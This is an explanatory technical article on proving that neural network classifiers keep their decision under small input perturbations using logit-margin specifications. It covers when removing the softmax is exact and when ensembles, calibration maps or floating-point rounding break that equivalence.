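# Logit-margin specifications: verifying a classifier's decision without its softmax, and what that leaves unproved

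## Classifiers, softmax and the question a robustness verifier answers

A logit-margin specification is a formal statement about the raw scores that a neural network gives to each class. Researchers use these specifications to prove that a classifier keeps its decision when its input changes slightly. For example, they might prove that a picture of a stop sign is still classified as a stop sign after every pixel shifts by one shade. Programs called neural network verifiers produce these proofs by analyzing all the inputs in a region at once instead of testing them one by one. Most of these proofs use the raw scores and leave out the classifier's last step, the softmax function, which turns the scores into probabilities.

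### From an input to a class

A classifier takes a list of numbers and picks one of K classes. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels gives a list of 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel, and in CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of such images, K is 10. The network works through the list in layers. Each unit of a layer, or neuron, takes the numbers h_1, …, h_n from the layer before it and forms a weighted sum

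g = w_1 h_1 + … + w_n h_n + b,

where the weights w and the constant b come from training and no longer change. The neuron then applies an activation function to g and passes the result on. The activation has to be nonlinear. Without that, as Fang and Serra (2026), in *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks*, point out, the whole stack of layers would be no more expressive than a linear regression.

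The activation that matters most for verification is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which maps a number u to max(0, u). Fang and Serra draw a small network with two inputs and five ReLU neurons. Its first neuron computes max(0, x_2 − 0.7), so it outputs 0 until the second input passes 0.7 and increases linearly after that. Together the five neurons divide the unit square into 12 regions, and within each region the network's output is a linear function of the inputs. Such a network is called piecewise-linear, as is one with max-pooling nodes, which output the largest of their inputs and are common in image classifiers.

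The last layer of a classifier has one neuron per class and no activation. Its outputs are the logits z_1, …, z_K: real numbers of either sign, on no fixed scale. Softmax converts them into probabilities by the formula

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)).

Each p_i lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to 1. Suppose there are three classes and the logits are 3, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, their sum is 23.8, and the probabilities come to 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The classifier predicts class 1, because the first entry is the largest. The index of the largest entry of a vector is its argmax. (Two entries may tie for first place; Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, simply assumes that they don't.)

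The computation has produced a predicted class and its probability, which is the classifier's confidence. Logits of 1.2, 1 and 0 would have given the same class with a confidence of only 0.472, so the class alone does not determine the confidence. Calibration is a separate property, which concerns whether predictions made with a confidence of 0.844, for example, are right about 84% of the time.

### Robustness as a specification

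An adversarial example is an input that differs only slightly from an ordinary one, often by less than a person can see, but that a neural classifier puts in a different class. Albarghouthi gives the example of a lightly vandalised stop sign that a self-driving car may miss. Testing can find adversarial examples, but it can't show that there are none, since even a tiny neighbourhood of one image contains far more inputs than anyone could try.

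To prove their absence, one must first specify which inputs to check. The usual perturbation region consists of every input x′ within a distance ε of a given input x (‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε) in some chosen norm. Under the maximum norm, each number in the input may change by up to ε independently of the others, so the region is a box. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes an image-classifier benchmark that uses CIFAR-10 images with ε = 1/255, one step on a 256-level colour scale. The annual competition, which compares verifiers on common hardware, also uses other kinds of region. In one benchmark, the box covers all the pixel values that a camera could record while it moves by a hundredth of a millimetre. In another, it encloses the numerical representations of many rewordings of one sentence.

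Argmax robustness means that if the network predicts class y at x, then y also has the largest logit at every x′ in the region. It does not require y to be the correct label, though benchmark designers usually start from inputs that the network classifies correctly.

A verifier needs this as a specification, which pairs a condition on the inputs with a condition that the outputs must then satisfy. For robustness, the input condition is that the input lies in the region, and the output condition is that class y wins. The competition's files instead describe a counterexample, which is an input inside the box at which some other class wins. If no such input exists, the network is robust there. Theoretical work uses the same inversion. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) defines verification as deciding whether there is an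 input that, together with the network's output for it, satisfies a given property. In practice, that property describes the bad behaviour.

### What a verifier returns

A verifier can end in one of three ways. It may return a certificate, which is a proof that the specification holds for every input in the region. It may return a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. It may also run out of time or stop without an answer. α,β-CROWN, the winning tool of 2026, proved the specification in 1,982 of the 3,373 problems in the competition's main track and found counterexamples for 1,182.

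A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a decision. Isac and colleagues define soundness slightly more strictly, also requiring that any counterexample the verifier reports be real. A method can easily be one without the other. For example, a program that answered "undecided" to everything would be sound but not complete.

A sound verification algorithm can still be implemented incorrectly. To catch such errors, one of the competition's benchmarks encodes 100 logic puzzles with known answers in ReLU networks. Ladner and colleagues list wrong results or missing counterexamples for eight of the thirteen tools, ranging from a single case each for α,β-CROWN and another tool to 955 for an early-stage entrant with a bug in its counterexample output. Rounding can also cause errors. Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic,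 but the deployed network rounds at every step, so a case very close to the boundary between two classes can fall on different sides in the proof and in the program. The organisers now penalise a tool's proof because of another tool's counterexample only if the counterexample violates the property with zero tolerance when run in their own reference software. Most tools return only a verdict, although the word "certificate" suggests more. Ladner and colleagues name proofs that others could check as a longer-term goal.

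### Bounds and case splits

Most of the strongest verifiers combine two techniques, one of which is bound propagation. It starts from the ranges of the inputs and computes, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain each neuron's value. If the resulting output range contains only values the property permits, the property holds.

The simplest version is interval arithmetic. Take an input x between −1 and 1 and a network that outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each term lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts the output between 0 and 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two neurons are never active together, but the intervals carry no record that both depend on the same x. Linear bounds do. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, enclosed the graph of a ReLU in a triangle: if its input c ranges from a negative number l to a positive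 number u, its output d satisfies

d ≥ 0, d ≥ c and d ≤ u(c − l)/(u − l).

In the example the two upper edges are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. They add up to exactly 1.

In a deep network the slack in the triangles builds up, and the final bounds may allow a violation that no input produces. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls this a false alarm. Bound propagation alone is therefore sound but incomplete. The second technique, branch-and-bound, fixes this by splitting the problem. As *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes it, the verifier either cuts the input region into pieces or picks a neuron whose input could have either sign and treats the two signs as separate cases. Once the sign is fixed, the ReLU is exactly linear and its triangle becomes a line. In the example, a cut at x = 0 lowers even the interval-arithmetic bound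 to 1. The verifier then computes new bounds for each piece. It certifies the property once all the pieces pass, and refutes it as soon as one yields a counterexample.

The drawback is that the number of pieces can grow exponentially, as *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes. Some such difficulty is to be expected, because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves every instance of an NP-complete problem quickly. Progress has still been large. The early work that Ehlers described in 2017 dealt with networks of 6 nodes and found 26 nodes challenging, whereas the 2026 competition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But much smaller networks can also be hard to verify. On six image classifiers of this kind, which their developers had trained specifically to be provably robust, α,β-CROWN failed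 to settle 2,994 of 60,000 robustness questions within 1,000 seconds each. For one of the six, the failure rate was above 14%.

### Where softmax gets in the way

All of this suits piecewise-linear functions. Fang and Serra describe the exact encoding, in which each ReLU becomes a few linear constraints plus one binary variable, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it isn't. Fixing every binary variable leaves a linear program, which standard solvers handle routinely. Softmax doesn't fit this scheme because it contains exponentials and a division, and no finite set of linear pieces reproduces it exactly. Fang and Serra write that a network with softmax cannot go directly into a linear optimisation model.

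The theoretical gap may be wider still. A complete verifier exists for piecewise-linear networks, however slow, because it can in principle check every combination of active and inactive neurons. Isac and colleagues studied networks that may also use the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent and a logarithmic variant of ReLU, all of which involve exponentials or logarithms. They proved that a sound and complete verifier for these networks exists if and only if some algorithm can decide the truth of every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s whether such an algorithm exists. The question remains open, and *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) still describes a positive answer as a conjecture. The theorem does not cover softmax directly, but softmax over two classes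 is the sigmoid of the difference between their logits.

A verifier can still approximate softmax. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) derives curved upper and lower bounds that serve the same purpose as Ehlers's triangle. Sometimes a verifier has to approximate softmax, as in transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. They apply softmax inside their attention layers, and later layers depend on its exact values. According to *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), existing verifiers have to relax softmax there and lose certificates when the relaxation is too loose.

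When the softmax is instead at the very end of the network, most researchers have left it out. Wei and colleagues observed in 2023 that most verification work had dealt with the pre-softmax outputs of piecewise-linear networks, while formal reasoning about the probabilities was under-explored. Ehlers had earlier argued that a verifier need not consider softmax nodes because developers often use them during training and remove them before deployment. That is fair for a system that acts on the class alone, but one that reports or acts on a confidence still has to compute the softmax when it runs. Fang and Serra offer a firmer reason, which is that the largest input to softmax always corresponds to its largest output, so the search for a change of class can use the logits instead. This argument depends only on the order of the probabilities, and a proof that the class stays fixed does not establish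 how large they are.

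## Why removing the softmax does not change the predicted class

The proof takes one line. All K softmax probabilities have the same denominator, so it cancels in the ratio of any two of them:

p_i / p_j = exp(z_i) / exp(z_j) = exp(z_i − z_j).

The ratio p_i/p_j equals exp(z_i − z_j), which is greater than 1 when z_i is larger than z_j, less than 1 when z_i is smaller, and equal to 1 when they are equal. This holds for every pair of classes, so the logits and the probabilities rank the classes in the same order, and the same class comes first in both. In the earlier example, the logits 3 and 1 gave probabilities of 0.844 and 0.114, whose ratio is about 7.4, or exp(3 − 1).

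Suppose the network assigns an input x to class y, and let x′ be any input in the perturbation region and j any other class. At x′, z_j exceeds z_y if and only if p_j exceeds p_y, so the network has the same adversarial examples with or without the softmax. Removing the softmax is therefore exact, unlike the triangle relaxation that a verifier may use for a ReLU, and any certificate or counterexample for one version of the network also holds for the other.

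Fang and Serra treat the search for an adversarial example as an optimisation problem. To find out whether a small perturbation can make class j more probable than the correct class i, one could maximise p_j − p_i and check whether the maximum is positive. They note that maximising the logit difference z_j − z_i instead still produces an adversarial perturbation if one exists.

The perturbation that maximises z_j − z_i need not be the one that maximises p_j − p_i. Let the logits of classes i, j and k be 0, 1 and 5 at one input and 0, 0.5 and −5 at another. The difference z_j − z_i is larger at the first input (1 against 0.5), but p_j − p_i is larger at the second (0.244 against 0.011), because class k has nearly all the probability at the first. The two differences always have the same sign, so either can be used to decide whether class j can overtake class i. The replacement fails when the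 size of the output also matters. Fang and Serra give the example of a network with a single sigmoid output, where one can maximise the sigmoid's input instead of the sigmoid itself, but not if the objective adds another quantity to the sigmoid.

### Only differences between logits matter

The same cancellation makes softmax blind to any constant added to all the logits. Adding c to each logit multiplies every exponential by exp(c), above and below the line, so the logits 3, 1, 0 and the logits 103, 101, 100 give the same probabilities. This property, shift invariance, is easy to see in the form of softmax that Wei and colleagues work with, which comes from dividing the numerator and the denominator by exp(z_i):

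p_i = 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(z_j − z_i) over all j other than i).

Conversely, if two logit vectors give the same probabilities, their pairwise logit differences are equal, so the vectors can differ only by a constant added to every logit.

Software relies on shift invariance whenever it computes a softmax. In 32-bit floating point (fp32), the usual default in machine-learning libraries, exp(z) overflows once z passes about 88. All the standard frameworks therefore subtract the largest logit from every logit first, as Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) describe in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*. The largest exponential is then exp(0) = 1. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (2019) analyzes the rounding error and finds that this subtraction does not make the result less accurate.

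### What "monotonic" means for softmax

People often justify dropping the softmax by calling it monotonic. For the sigmoid, which has one input and one output, this means that a larger input gives a larger output. Softmax has K inputs and K outputs, so the word could mean two things, which Rahimi, Shaban and colleagues (2020) name separately in *Intra Order-Preserving Functions for Calibration of Multi-Class Neural Networks*. A map is intra order-preserving if its output always ranks the entries in the same way as its input, keeping every tie and every strict inequality. It is inter order-preserving if raising some input entries, and lowering none, never lowers any output entry.

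Softmax is intra order-preserving, as the proof above shows, but it is not inter order-preserving. Suppose the logits are (2, 0, 0) at one input and (3, 2.5, 0) at another. No logit falls and the first rises from 2 to 3, yet the probability of class 1 drops from 0.787 to 0.604 because the second logit rises by more. Something similar must happen in any map whose outputs add up to 1, since they can't all rise together. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (2018) makes the same point about attacks, where raising the top logit need not raise its probability if another logit rises further.

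A class's probability depends on the differences between its logit and all the others, so comparing its logit alone at two inputs does not show at which one its probability is higher. Wei and colleagues note that p_1 strictly decreases as any difference z_j − z_1 increases. If z_1 − z_j is at least as large at the second input as at the first for every other class j, then p_1 is at least as high there.

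### Other output maps

Deployed classifiers often apply something other than a plain softmax to the logits, and then the equivalence needs checking again. Several common alternatives preserve the order of the logits, and therefore the predicted class. Log-softmax does so because it subtracts the same number, the logarithm of the sum of all the logits' exponentials, from every logit. Dividing all the logits by a temperature T > 0 changes the confidence but keeps the order. Applying the same strictly increasing function to every logit also keeps the order.

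Rahimi and colleagues proved that a continuous, order-preserving map that treats each class separately must apply the same strictly increasing function to every logit. If classes 1 and 2 both have logit a, an order-preserving map must give them equal outputs, so the functions for the two classes agree at a. Since a can be any number, they are the same function. Other order-preserving maps exist if each output can depend on the whole logit vector. We can build one by sorting the logits, replacing each gap between neighbours with a new gap, and putting the entries back in their original positions. Positive gaps must stay positive and zero gaps must stay zero, but the size of each new gap can depend on all the logits.

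Their interest was in post-hoc calibration, in which a developer adds a correction to a trained network so that its confidence better matches its accuracy. Such a correction leaves the top-k set unchanged for every k if and only if it is intra order-preserving. A certificate for the raw logits then remains valid after the correction. (For the predicted class alone, less will do. A map that sometimes swapped second and third place would not affect the argmax.)

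Scaling each class's logit by a different factor can change the predicted class. If the logits are 2 and 1.5 and a correction halves only the first, they become 1 and 1.5, and the prediction switches to the second class. Dirichlet calibration, one of the methods that Rahimi and colleagues compared with their own, learns a linear transformation of the logits and can reorder the classes. A verifier can handle this correction as one more linear layer of the network, but it can't reuse a certificate proved for the uncorrected network.

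Removing the softmax can also change the predicted class when an application adds up probabilities over groups of classes. Suppose a classifier has one class for cats and two for breeds of dog, and the application only needs to tell cats from dogs. With logits of 1 for the cat and 0.6 for each breed, the probabilities are 0.427, 0.286 and 0.286. The cat has the largest logit, but "dog" has the higher total probability, 0.573. The softmax denominator still cancels, so one can compare exp(z_cat) with the sum of the exponentials for the dog breeds, but that comparison is not linear in the logits. The cat is more probable than m breeds combined if its logit exceeds each of theirs by more than ln m (0.69 for two breeds). This sufficient condition is linear, but it is stricter than necessary when one breed is much more likely than the rest.

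### Ensembles that average probabilities

An ensemble runs several networks and combines their outputs, usually by averaging. If it averages the logits and applies softmax last, its logit margin is the mean of its members' margins, and the same proof applies. If each network applies its own softmax and the ensemble averages the probabilities, one can't simply remove the softmax, because it comes before the averaging.

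An ensemble that averages its networks' logits can predict a different class from one that averages their probabilities. Suppose three networks each choose between two classes, and their margins of class 1 over class 2 are +10, −2 and −2. The mean margin is +2, so averaging the logits gives class 1. For a margin m, the probability of class 1 is 1 / (1 + exp(−m)), which is 0.99995, 0.119 and 0.119 for the three networks. The mean probability is 0.413, so averaging the probabilities gives class 2. A larger margin in the first network wouldn't change this, because its probability can't exceed 1 and the mean would still be about 0.413. When the ensemble averages logits, any margin above 4 in the first network outweighs the other two.

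*Coupled Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2017) shows that averaging log-probabilities gives the same class as averaging logits, because each network's log-probabilities differ from its logits by a constant that is the same for all classes. Averaging log-probabilities is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities. In the example, the geometric means are 0.242 for class 1 and 0.033 for class 2, and their ratio is again exp(2). Class 2 has the lower mean because the first network gives it a probability of 0.000045, and a single factor that small makes the whole product small.

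Both kinds of ensemble are in use. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) describes the arithmetic mean of the probabilities as a very popular choice. *The Relative Performance of Ensemble Methods with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) argues for it because different networks may produce scores of different magnitudes, and the network with the largest scores would then dominate an average of logits. Burenko and Vetrov (2026), in *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles*, combined networks trained on different kinds of data, such as sound and images, and found it crucial to average logits in both training and testing.

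Before verifying an ensemble, one has to know whether it averages logits or probabilities. If it averages probabilities, proving that the mean logit margin stays positive throughout a region does not prove that the predicted class stays the same. It is enough to prove that class y has the largest logit in every network at every input in the region, because y then has the largest probability in every network and therefore the largest average. But this condition is strict, and people use ensembles partly because they can be right when some of their networks are wrong. Without such a proof, the verifier has to bound the softmax itself, as Wei and colleagues did for the uncertainty estimates of ensembles.

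### Ties and rounding

Everything so far assumes exact real numbers. Even then, a specification has to say what happens in a tie, since the argmax then depends on a tie-breaking rule, such as taking the class with the lowest index. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) counts an input as safe if no class scores higher than y, so it accepts ties. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) requires every margin to be strictly positive, so the tie-breaking rule never matters.

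Rounding in computer arithmetic can also create ties. For example, fp32 can distinguish the logits 0 and 10^−9, so their argmax is class 2. The softmax routine subtracts the larger logit from both, leaving −10^−9 and 0, and then takes exponentials. The first exponential should be 0.999999999, but it rounds to 1 because the largest fp32 number below 1 is about 0.99999994. Both probabilities are then exactly 0.5. A program that breaks ties in favour of the lowest index returns class 1, so the softmax has changed the predicted class.

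The cause is the uneven spacing of floating-point numbers. As Barron and colleagues explain, fp32 can represent numbers as small as about 10^−38 near 0, but adding less than about 10^−7 to 1 leaves it at 1. They were concerned with the opposite extreme, where one logit is far ahead. With two classes, the top probability rounds to exactly 1 once the margin passes about 16.6 in fp32, or only 5.5 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning. This does not change the predicted class, because the other probabilities are still less than 1. But rounding can erase the order of the runners-up. In fp32, logits of 200, 50 and 0 become probabilities of 1, 0 and 0.

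Rounding can make two classes tie, but it can't reverse their order as long as the library's exponential function never decreases as its input grows. This is because softmax subtracts the same number from every entry of a logit vector, takes exponentials and divides by the same sum, and rounding to the nearest number never swaps two values. Some functions that increase mathematically can decrease when computed in floating point. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, an activation function that computes x / (|x| + 1). In fp32 it returns 0.9375 for an input of 15 but about 0.93749994 for an input of about 15.000003, because the denominator rounds up. Their benchmark of 912 problems includes monotonicity checks for the exponential and for a softmax layer. Eight software verifiers, which analyse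 the program code instead of an idealised network, gave correct verdicts on an average of 11% of the problems and wrong ones on 3%.

A larger problem arises before the softmax, because the computer also rounds the logits, while most verifiers assume exact arithmetic. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used this discrepancy to find cases in which two verifiers were unsound. Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier can be sound for the exact network but not for the deployed one. The rounded result can depend on the order of the additions. In 64-bit arithmetic, evaluated from left to right, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. The order a program uses can vary with the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. Interval arithmetic covers the deployed result if it follows the same order and precision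 as the deployed program, which requires knowing both.

To test this, they built image classifiers whose behaviour depended on such details. One was 98.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic. Every verifier they tried missed the altered behaviour of at least one network. The networks were built for this purpose, so the result shows that verifiers can be fooled but doesn't measure how often an ordinary certificate is wrong.

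Murray tested a certifier that computes a number L_j for each rival class j, which bounds how fast the margin m_j can change as the input moves. The certifier accepts an input x if m_j(x) > L_j ε for every rival. On three image classifiers with ordinary training, Murray found pairs of inputs that refuted certificates, but only for values of ε between roughly 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6. At the values normally used for these networks, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search starting from the test images found none. After Murray altered the weights to magnify the rounding errors, the certifier still accepted 9,549 of 10,000 images of handwritten digits, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For a CIFAR-10 network, at least 370 certificates were false, or 7.9% of them.

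Murray then derived a check that allows for rounding:

m̂_j(x) − L_j ε − (E_x + E_region) > 0.

Here m̂_j(x) is the difference between the two logits as the computer calculates them, E_x bounds the effect of rounding on that difference at x, and E_region does the same for every other input in the region. The proof needs both terms because L_j applies only to exact arithmetic, so the proof has to go from the computed margin at x to the exact margin at x, then to the exact margin at x′, and finally to the computed margin at x′. The bounds also have to account for rounding in each logit separately, because the two errors may not cancel when the logits are subtracted. Few certificates are lost by adding these terms except on CIFAR-10, where Murray recovered most of the lost certificates by measuring how far the 32-bit network departed from a 64-bit run.

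This check guarantees the argmax of the computed logits. If the deployed program takes the argmax of the probabilities instead, two logits with a positive margin could still round to equal probabilities, as 0 and 10^−9 did. Requiring the left-hand side to exceed about 10^−6 instead of 0 is enough to give the two classes different probabilities in an fp32 softmax.

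## Writing robustness as pairwise logit differences

Softmax keeps the logits in order, so a verifier only has to compare the logit of the reference class y with those of the other classes. The logit margin of y over a rival class j at an input x is

m_j(x) = z_y(x) − z_j(x).

Class y has the largest logit at an input exactly when all K − 1 of its margins are positive there. A network is therefore robust on a perturbation region if and only if, for every rival j, the smallest value of m_j over the region is positive. Comparisons between two rivals don't matter, so with ten classes, only the 9 pairs that include y need checking, out of 45.

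Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, also define an overall margin m(x), the smallest of the m_j(x), and call the network robust if m stays positive. The two definitions agree because minimising over the rivals and over the inputs gives the same number in either order. A verifier can therefore check each rival separately, even though each rival's logit may come closest to y's at a different input.

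### The specification matrix

Each margin is a linear function of the logits, with coefficient +1 for class y, −1 for class j and 0 for the rest. Stacking these coefficients, one row per rival, gives the specification matrix C. With three classes and y = 1, its rows are (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1), and Cz is (z_1 − z_2, z_1 − z_3). *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), whose method is now part of α,β-CROWN, describes C as an extra linear layer at the end of the network. To require every margin to exceed t, one subtracts t from each output of that layer.

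The classifier's own last layer is also linear. It computes z = Wh + b, where h lists the values of the last hidden layer. Two linear layers in a row amount to a single one, so C can be folded into the last layer:

m_j = (W_y − W_j) · h + (b_y − b_j),

where W_y is the row of weights for class y. The network now has K − 1 outputs, each of them a margin, and the separate logits have disappeared. In real arithmetic this leaves every margin unchanged. (The deployed program still computes and rounds two separate logits, so Murray's allowance for rounding in each of them remains necessary.) What folding improves is the bound that a verifier can prove.

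### A three-class example

A small network shows the improvement. It has one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and three classes:

h_1 = ReLU(x), h_2 = ReLU(−x)

z_1 = 3h_1 + 3h_2 + 2

z_2 = 4h_1 + 3h_2

z_3 = 3h_1 + 4h_2

At x = 0 the logits are 2, 0 and 0, so the network predicts class 1. We can first try interval arithmetic to check whether it does so for every x in the range. Both hidden values lie between 0 and 1, so z_1 is in [2, 8] and z_2 and z_3 are in [0, 7]. These intervals overlap, so they don't show whether class 1 always has the largest logit. Subtracting them gives only m_2 ≥ 2 − 7 = −5, which doesn't rule out class 2 beating class 1 by as much as 5 for some x.

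Folding first gives

m_2 = 2 − h_1 and m_3 = 2 − h_2.

Both margins lie in [1, 2], so class 1 has the largest logit everywhere. The intervals for the hidden neurons are the same as before, and only the last step has changed.

Better bounds on the separate logits would not have been enough. Ehlers's triangle relaxation narrows z_1 to [2, 5] and z_2 to [0, 4], which are the exact ranges. They still overlap, because z_1 is lowest at x = 0 while z_2 is highest at x = 1, where z_1 is 5. A verifier that bounds the logits separately could prove the decision by splitting the input range. Even with exact ranges on every piece, it would need at least five pieces, for example with cuts at ±0.45 and ±0.83, whereas bounding the margins requires no splitting.

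### What cancels and what does not

Every logit is a weighted sum of the same hidden values. In m_2, the term 3h_2 occurs in both logits and cancels. Most of the h_1 term also cancels, because h_1 has weight 3 in one logit and 4 in the other. Computing a separate interval for each logit loses this cancellation because it allows a hidden neuron to take one value in z_y and a different value in z_j.

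We can calculate how much this costs. Suppose interval arithmetic places each hidden value h_i within a distance r_i of some midpoint. If a verifier subtracts separate logit intervals, the margin can fall below its value at the midpoints by the sum of (|W_yi| + |W_ji|) r_i over all hidden neurons i. After folding, it can fall by only the sum of |W_yi − W_ji| r_i. The lower bound therefore rises by

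2 × the sum of min(|W_yi|, |W_ji|) r_i,

taken over the neurons whose two weights have the same sign. In the example each r_i is 0.5 and the smaller weight is 3 for both neurons, so the gain is 2 × (1.5 + 1.5) = 6. That is the step from −5 to 1. A neuron with weights of opposite signs contributes nothing, since its lowest contribution to z_y and its highest to z_j occur at the same value.

Folding removes only the slack from the last layer. Two hidden neurons may also depend on each other, and folding does not cancel their terms. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such networks in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*. In one of their designs, the margin is a positive constant plus an average of terms ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c), where b is greater than c. No term can be negative, because both ReLUs receive the same s.

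For a single term with b = 0.5, c = −0.5, s ranging over [−1, 1] and a constant of 0.1, the true minimum of the margin is 0.1. Interval arithmetic gives −0.4 and the triangles give −0.025, so neither certifies the class, although the margin is already in folded form. Splitting on the sign of s − 0.5 is enough to certify it. Large networks contain many such pairs, so they can require many splits. Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 46 problems of this design, all robust by construction, with a limit of ten minutes each. Each verifier certified between 31 and 36 of them.

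### From the first uses to current verifiers

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, minimised z_y − z_j for each rival class j over a convex set containing every logit vector that inputs in the perturbation region can produce. Because they built the set from Ehlers's triangles, each minimisation was a linear program.

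Solving a linear program for every image and every rival took too long, so they used duality. Any feasible solution of the dual problem, even a suboptimal one, gives a lower bound on the margin. They obtained such a solution from one backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network, starting from the margin's coefficients. To cover all the rivals at once, they started the pass from a matrix with one column of coefficients per class.

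They then trained networks to make these bounds large. They could use the usual cross-entropy loss because, like softmax, it does not change when the same constant is added to every logit, so it can take margins as input instead of logits. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.1, their classifier lacked a certificate for 5.82% of the test images, compared with all of them for a conventionally trained classifier.

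Wong and Kolter chose y in two ways. During training, y was the correct label, so a certificate showed that the network was right throughout the region. For a new input without a label, they used the predicted class, and the certificate showed only that the prediction was constant throughout the region.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, merged the margins into the last layer for interval arithmetic. They compared training with and without this merging and found a small but consistent improvement, mainly in networks of limited capacity. The improvement is modest beside the gain in the example, but they had trained their networks against interval bounds, and the weights had adapted to make those bounds tight. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, interval arithmetic alone gave an upper bound of 8.21% on the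 error rate under attack, and a solver that needs far more computation only lowered this to 8.05%. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how much merging helps on an ordinarily trained network, where interval bounds are much looser.

Current verifiers still use the same differences. Song, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, replace the last layer's weights with W_y − W_j and its constant with b_y − b_j before propagating bounds. In their system, one party supplies the network and another the input, and neither sees the other's data. The input's owner sends the coefficients +1 and −1 in masked form, so the network's owner does not learn which two classes the query compares.

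### Giving the conditions to a verifier

A verifier has to establish all K − 1 conditions. Song and colleagues use one query per rival, which is one of several ways to present them. Robustness is certified only if every query succeeds, so a counterexample against any rival refutes it and ends the check.

Zhou and colleagues combine the conditions into one output by adding a layer after the specification matrix to return the smallest margin. The verifier then tries to prove that this margin stays above 0. In the three-class example network, the new output is min(2 − h_1, 2 − h_2), which equals 2 − |x|. If y only had to beat at least one rival, the layer would return the largest margin instead. Ehlers had proposed a similar approach earlier. His solver accepted only lists of linear constraints that must all hold, so he suggested building any other combination into the network as an additional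 output neuron.

The way a tool handles the minimum layer affects the bound. It can take the smallest of the lower bounds on the margins, which is 1 in the example, and this loses nothing. A tool that supports only linear layers and ReLUs can use the identity

min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b).

With a = m_2 and b = m_3, interval arithmetic puts a in [1, 2], a − b in [−1, 1] and the ReLU in [0, 1]. The lower bound on the minimum is then 1 − 1 = 0, which is too weak to certify robustness. The identity is exact, but the bound is loose because interval arithmetic ignores the dependence between a and a − b.

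A mixed-integer program turns the question round and maximises z_j − z_y for each rival. In the exact encoding that Fang and Serra describe, the constraints for a ReLU with input g, output h and binary variable a also use a spare variable h̄:

g = h − h̄, 0 ≤ h ≤ H·a, 0 ≤ h̄ ≤ H̄·(1 − a).

If a = 1, then h̄ is 0 and h equals g. If a = 0, then h is 0 and g is 0 or negative. The constants H and H̄ must be at least as large as any value that h and h̄ can take. Constants that are too small exclude real inputs and can produce a false certificate, while very large ones cause numerical problems. For the example network, 1 is enough for both. The solver then maximises z_2 − z_1 = h_1 − 2 and finds a maximum of −1 at x = 1, so class 2's logit is always below class 1's. The solver can stop before finding the exact maximum if it has proved that the maximum is below 0 or has found an input where the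 difference is positive.

Troxell and colleagues changed the objective to find how far robustness extends. For each rival class j, they computed the smallest perturbation at which z_j reaches z_y. The smallest of these over all rivals is the network's exact robustness radius. Around x = 0 in the example network, m_2 reaches 0 at x = 2 and m_3 reaches 0 at x = −2, so the radius is 2.

The verification competition's counterexample files use a format called VNN-LIB. The opposite of "every margin is positive" is "some margin is 0 or negative", so the conditions joined by "and" become alternatives joined by "or". For the example network, the file would ask for a value of x such that

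−1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and (z_2 ≥ z_1 or z_3 ≥ z_1).

The problem is satisfiable (SAT) if such an x exists and unsatisfiable (UNSAT) if the network is robust. A tool may return UNSAT only after ruling out every alternative.

This is easy to get wrong in code. Troxell and colleagues found an open-source verifier whose preliminary solving step checked the alternatives in turn but appeared to return only the last result. If a counterexample existed for an earlier alternative but not for the last, the tool could report UNSAT for a network that was not robust. They found the error by testing the tool with perturbation radii larger than the exact one, where they knew a counterexample existed. The developers have since corrected it.

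### What the bounds prove

Verifiers usually compute bounds on a margin instead of its exact minimum. If the lower bound on m_j is positive for every rival class j, the verifier can certify the predicted class, however loose the bounds are.

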